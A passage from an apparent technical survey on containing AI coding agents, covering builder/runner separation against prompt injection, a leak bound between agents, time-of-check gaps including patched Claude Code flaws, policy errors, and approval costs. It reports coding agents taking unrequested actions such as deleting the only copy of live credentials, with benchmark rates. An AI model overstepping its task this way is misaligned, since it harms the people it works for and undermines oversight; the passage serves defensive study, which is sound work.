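| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of dependencies | Yes | A package cache |
| Build | Builder | The source code and the cache | No | The finished program |
| Run | Runner | The finished program | No | One new output folder |

A parent agent gives the runner the program's hash, so the runner can't run a different program from the one it was handed. A builder hijacked by an injection can put malicious code in the program but can't run the result, and a hijacked runner can't change the program. Build scripts and compiler plugins do run code during the build stage, so that stage still needs a good sandbox.

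L3M enforces some of this for every agent. No agent can issue a grant to itself, and a new agent's grant can't exceed its parent's. In a container build, a stage that sees private source code has no network access, and neither does any later stage. Only a human can approve an ordinary build script, and the approval lapses if anyone edits the script.

L3M provides the mechanisms for dividing work between a builder and a runner but doesn't enforce the division. It accepts a configuration that gives one agent both the private source code and unrestricted network access, so the coding agent's owner would still have to check who holds which grant.

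Lean has checked many of L3M's individual rules, including the one about grants at creation. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the rules work together but haven't proved it for the whole system. They also assume that the container software carries out the plan L3M gives it.

Another L3M pattern limits leaks. A private agent can read the source code but has no network access, and it sends questions to a researcher agent that can search the web but can't see the code. If each exchange contains one message of exactly k bytes, then:

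I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits

S is the source code, E is everything the researcher sends out, and Z is the public information it uses. The left side measures how much E reveals about S. The limit holds however much the researcher sends, but only if the message is the sole route between the two agents and its timing reveals nothing. L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on message size. Even a 100-byte message can carry 800 bits, enough for a 256-bit secret key.

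### The thing checked must be the thing used

All these designs depend on the result of a check still being true when the system acts on it. In a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For example, a maintainer might approve the latest code on a branch, and the coding agent might then add another change, which the release service publishes too. If the maintainer instead approves a specific commit by its hash, the release service can reject any other commit.

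The two patched Claude Code flaws on Rashidi's list involved a similar gap, because both could be triggered before the user had said whether to trust a project. Version 1.0.111 fixed the first, which let the project's code run, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025). Version 2.0.65 fixed the second, which exposed API keys, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*.

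Rashidi compares the first flaw to a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The program acted before the check, rather than after it as in the textbook form, but the consequence is similar because the user's answer did not control the action it was supposed to. The general fix is for the program not to use a project's code or settings until the user has answered.

Agents make these gaps longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a browser agent may take several seconds to decide what to do after looking at a page, and the page can change in that time. The browser gives the agent no way to check the page and act on it in a single step. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting prompts to avoid risky plans, monitoring for dangerous pairs of tool calls, and combining such pairs into one tool. According to Rashidi, these measures together reduced the share of affected runs only from 12%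 to 8%.

A hash works well for checking a file, but some facts change for harmless reasons. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent wants to promote to wider use. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A system that rejects every new version blocks the promotion in both cases. It is better to recheck, at the moment of the change, the facts that determine whether it is safe. For a release, one such fact is whether the exact commit being released passed its tests.

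### Mistakes in the policy or its enforcement

Several controls can enforce the same mistake. If the maintainer accidentally includes releases in the coding agent's grant, the delegation chain is still valid, the broker adds the credential and the log records the release as authorised.

Rashidi found that all the enforcement mechanisms in the July 2026 survey assumed the policy was correct, and that none of the papers studied what happens when it is wrong. Policy mistakes are probably common, since one study in the survey found that most of the lists of forbidden commands it tested were fragile.

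One simple rule can prevent more attacks than the rest of an elaborate policy system. In Ali and colleagues' tests, adding an outside policy check to ordinary role-based permissions raised the share of attacks prevented by 6.2 percentage points. Most of that gain came from a rule that stopped users from reaching another organisation's data. Compared with a system that already had this rule, the full check added only 2.3 points, and it wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests.

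The controls also assume that the parts enforcing the policy work. Jing assumes that the agent can't alter the gate or the log. Ali and colleagues exclude attacks on the operating system and the service that manages keys. L3M relies on the Linux kernel, Lean's compiler and several other programs. The runc flaws and the Pwn2Own results show that software of this kind fails. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, many supposedly separate sandboxes depended on the same package server. A company should therefore look for any machine, account or service whose failure would disable several controls.

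### Permitted actions that nobody requested

Even a correct policy usually allows more than any one task needs. *Overeager Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that has to tidy up a folder and deletes an old settings file containing the only copy of a live system's credentials. The agent completes the task, and it has permission to delete the file.

The 17.1% rate of unrequested actions that Rashidi cites comes from a test of Claude Code with the GLM-4.6 model on 76 scenarios. The rate was zero when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do and 17.1% when it did not. On a broader set of scenarios, including the statement lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points, so writing out the limits helps but may not help much.

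Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate, 27.7%, across the study's full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where the average was 10.8%. The same model had a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average than Claude Code, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The models are no longer current, and the scenarios are designed to tempt an agent to overstep, so these figures aren't estimates of everyday rates. But they suggest that the program around the model has a large effect on the rate.

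The coding agent's owner could let it change files that a rollback can restore, and save human approval for actions such as a release.

### Approvals, delays and lost tasks

L3M takes roughly this approach. Agents can act freely if L3M can undo the action or if a token limits its reach in advance. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a second model for review by default. Eisenach and colleagues tested the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, using Claude Opus 5 throughout:

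| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

The second and third rows show that L3M solves about a third fewer tasks without a shell. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell is harder to interpret because nobody had tuned L3M for performance.

Reviewing shell commands made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved. It took a median of 8.6 seconds per command and increased model calls by about 85%. The agent and the reviewer settled most disagreements themselves, so a human would have had to decide only 2.4% of the reviewed calls. That is few enough for a person to examine each one properly, but if the reviewer approves something harmful, the human never sees it.

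Asking a human to approve an action protects the system only if the human decides well. In Yang's study, five conclusions changed depending on whether sending an action to a person counted as stopping it. Jing pessimistically counts every request for approval as granted in the study's main figures, in case the agent can approve its own requests.

Fixed rules are much faster than model review, though they can slow down as records build up. Jing's gate took 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision with an empty log. With 50,000 entries, finding the oldest approval took 676 milliseconds, which improvements reduced to 228. An agent that makes a few hundred requests a day would log that many entries in a month or two.

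### Testing isolation and access control together

The research rarely shows which control would help most if a company can afford only one more. None of the five isolation papers and six access-control papers in Rashidi's survey compares the two kinds of control on a shared benchmark. Most of the papers use attacks that their own authors designed. None of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defence against the methods that have defeated real lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi's search may have missed some work.

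Later studies have narrowed the gap a little. Jing measured how much a real sandbox added to a policy gate, but for only one design. Ali and colleagues compared several layers, but with synthetic requests and simulated isolation. In a separate test on AgentDojo, they replayed attackers' tool calls through a policy gateway. The gateway blocked 88.9% of the harmful goals and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected, but they didn't compare it with a sandbox.

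Rashidi suggests running several isolation and access-control systems on the same collection of container weaknesses or risky commands. Researchers could also replay the unrequested actions from *Overeager Coding Agents* to count how many a permission system would have blocked. The coding agent's owner could run a smaller test by simulating the four compromises in a disposable copy of the deployment, switching off one control at a time. The owner could also run ordinary bug fixes in each configuration to measure how much each control interferes with useful work.
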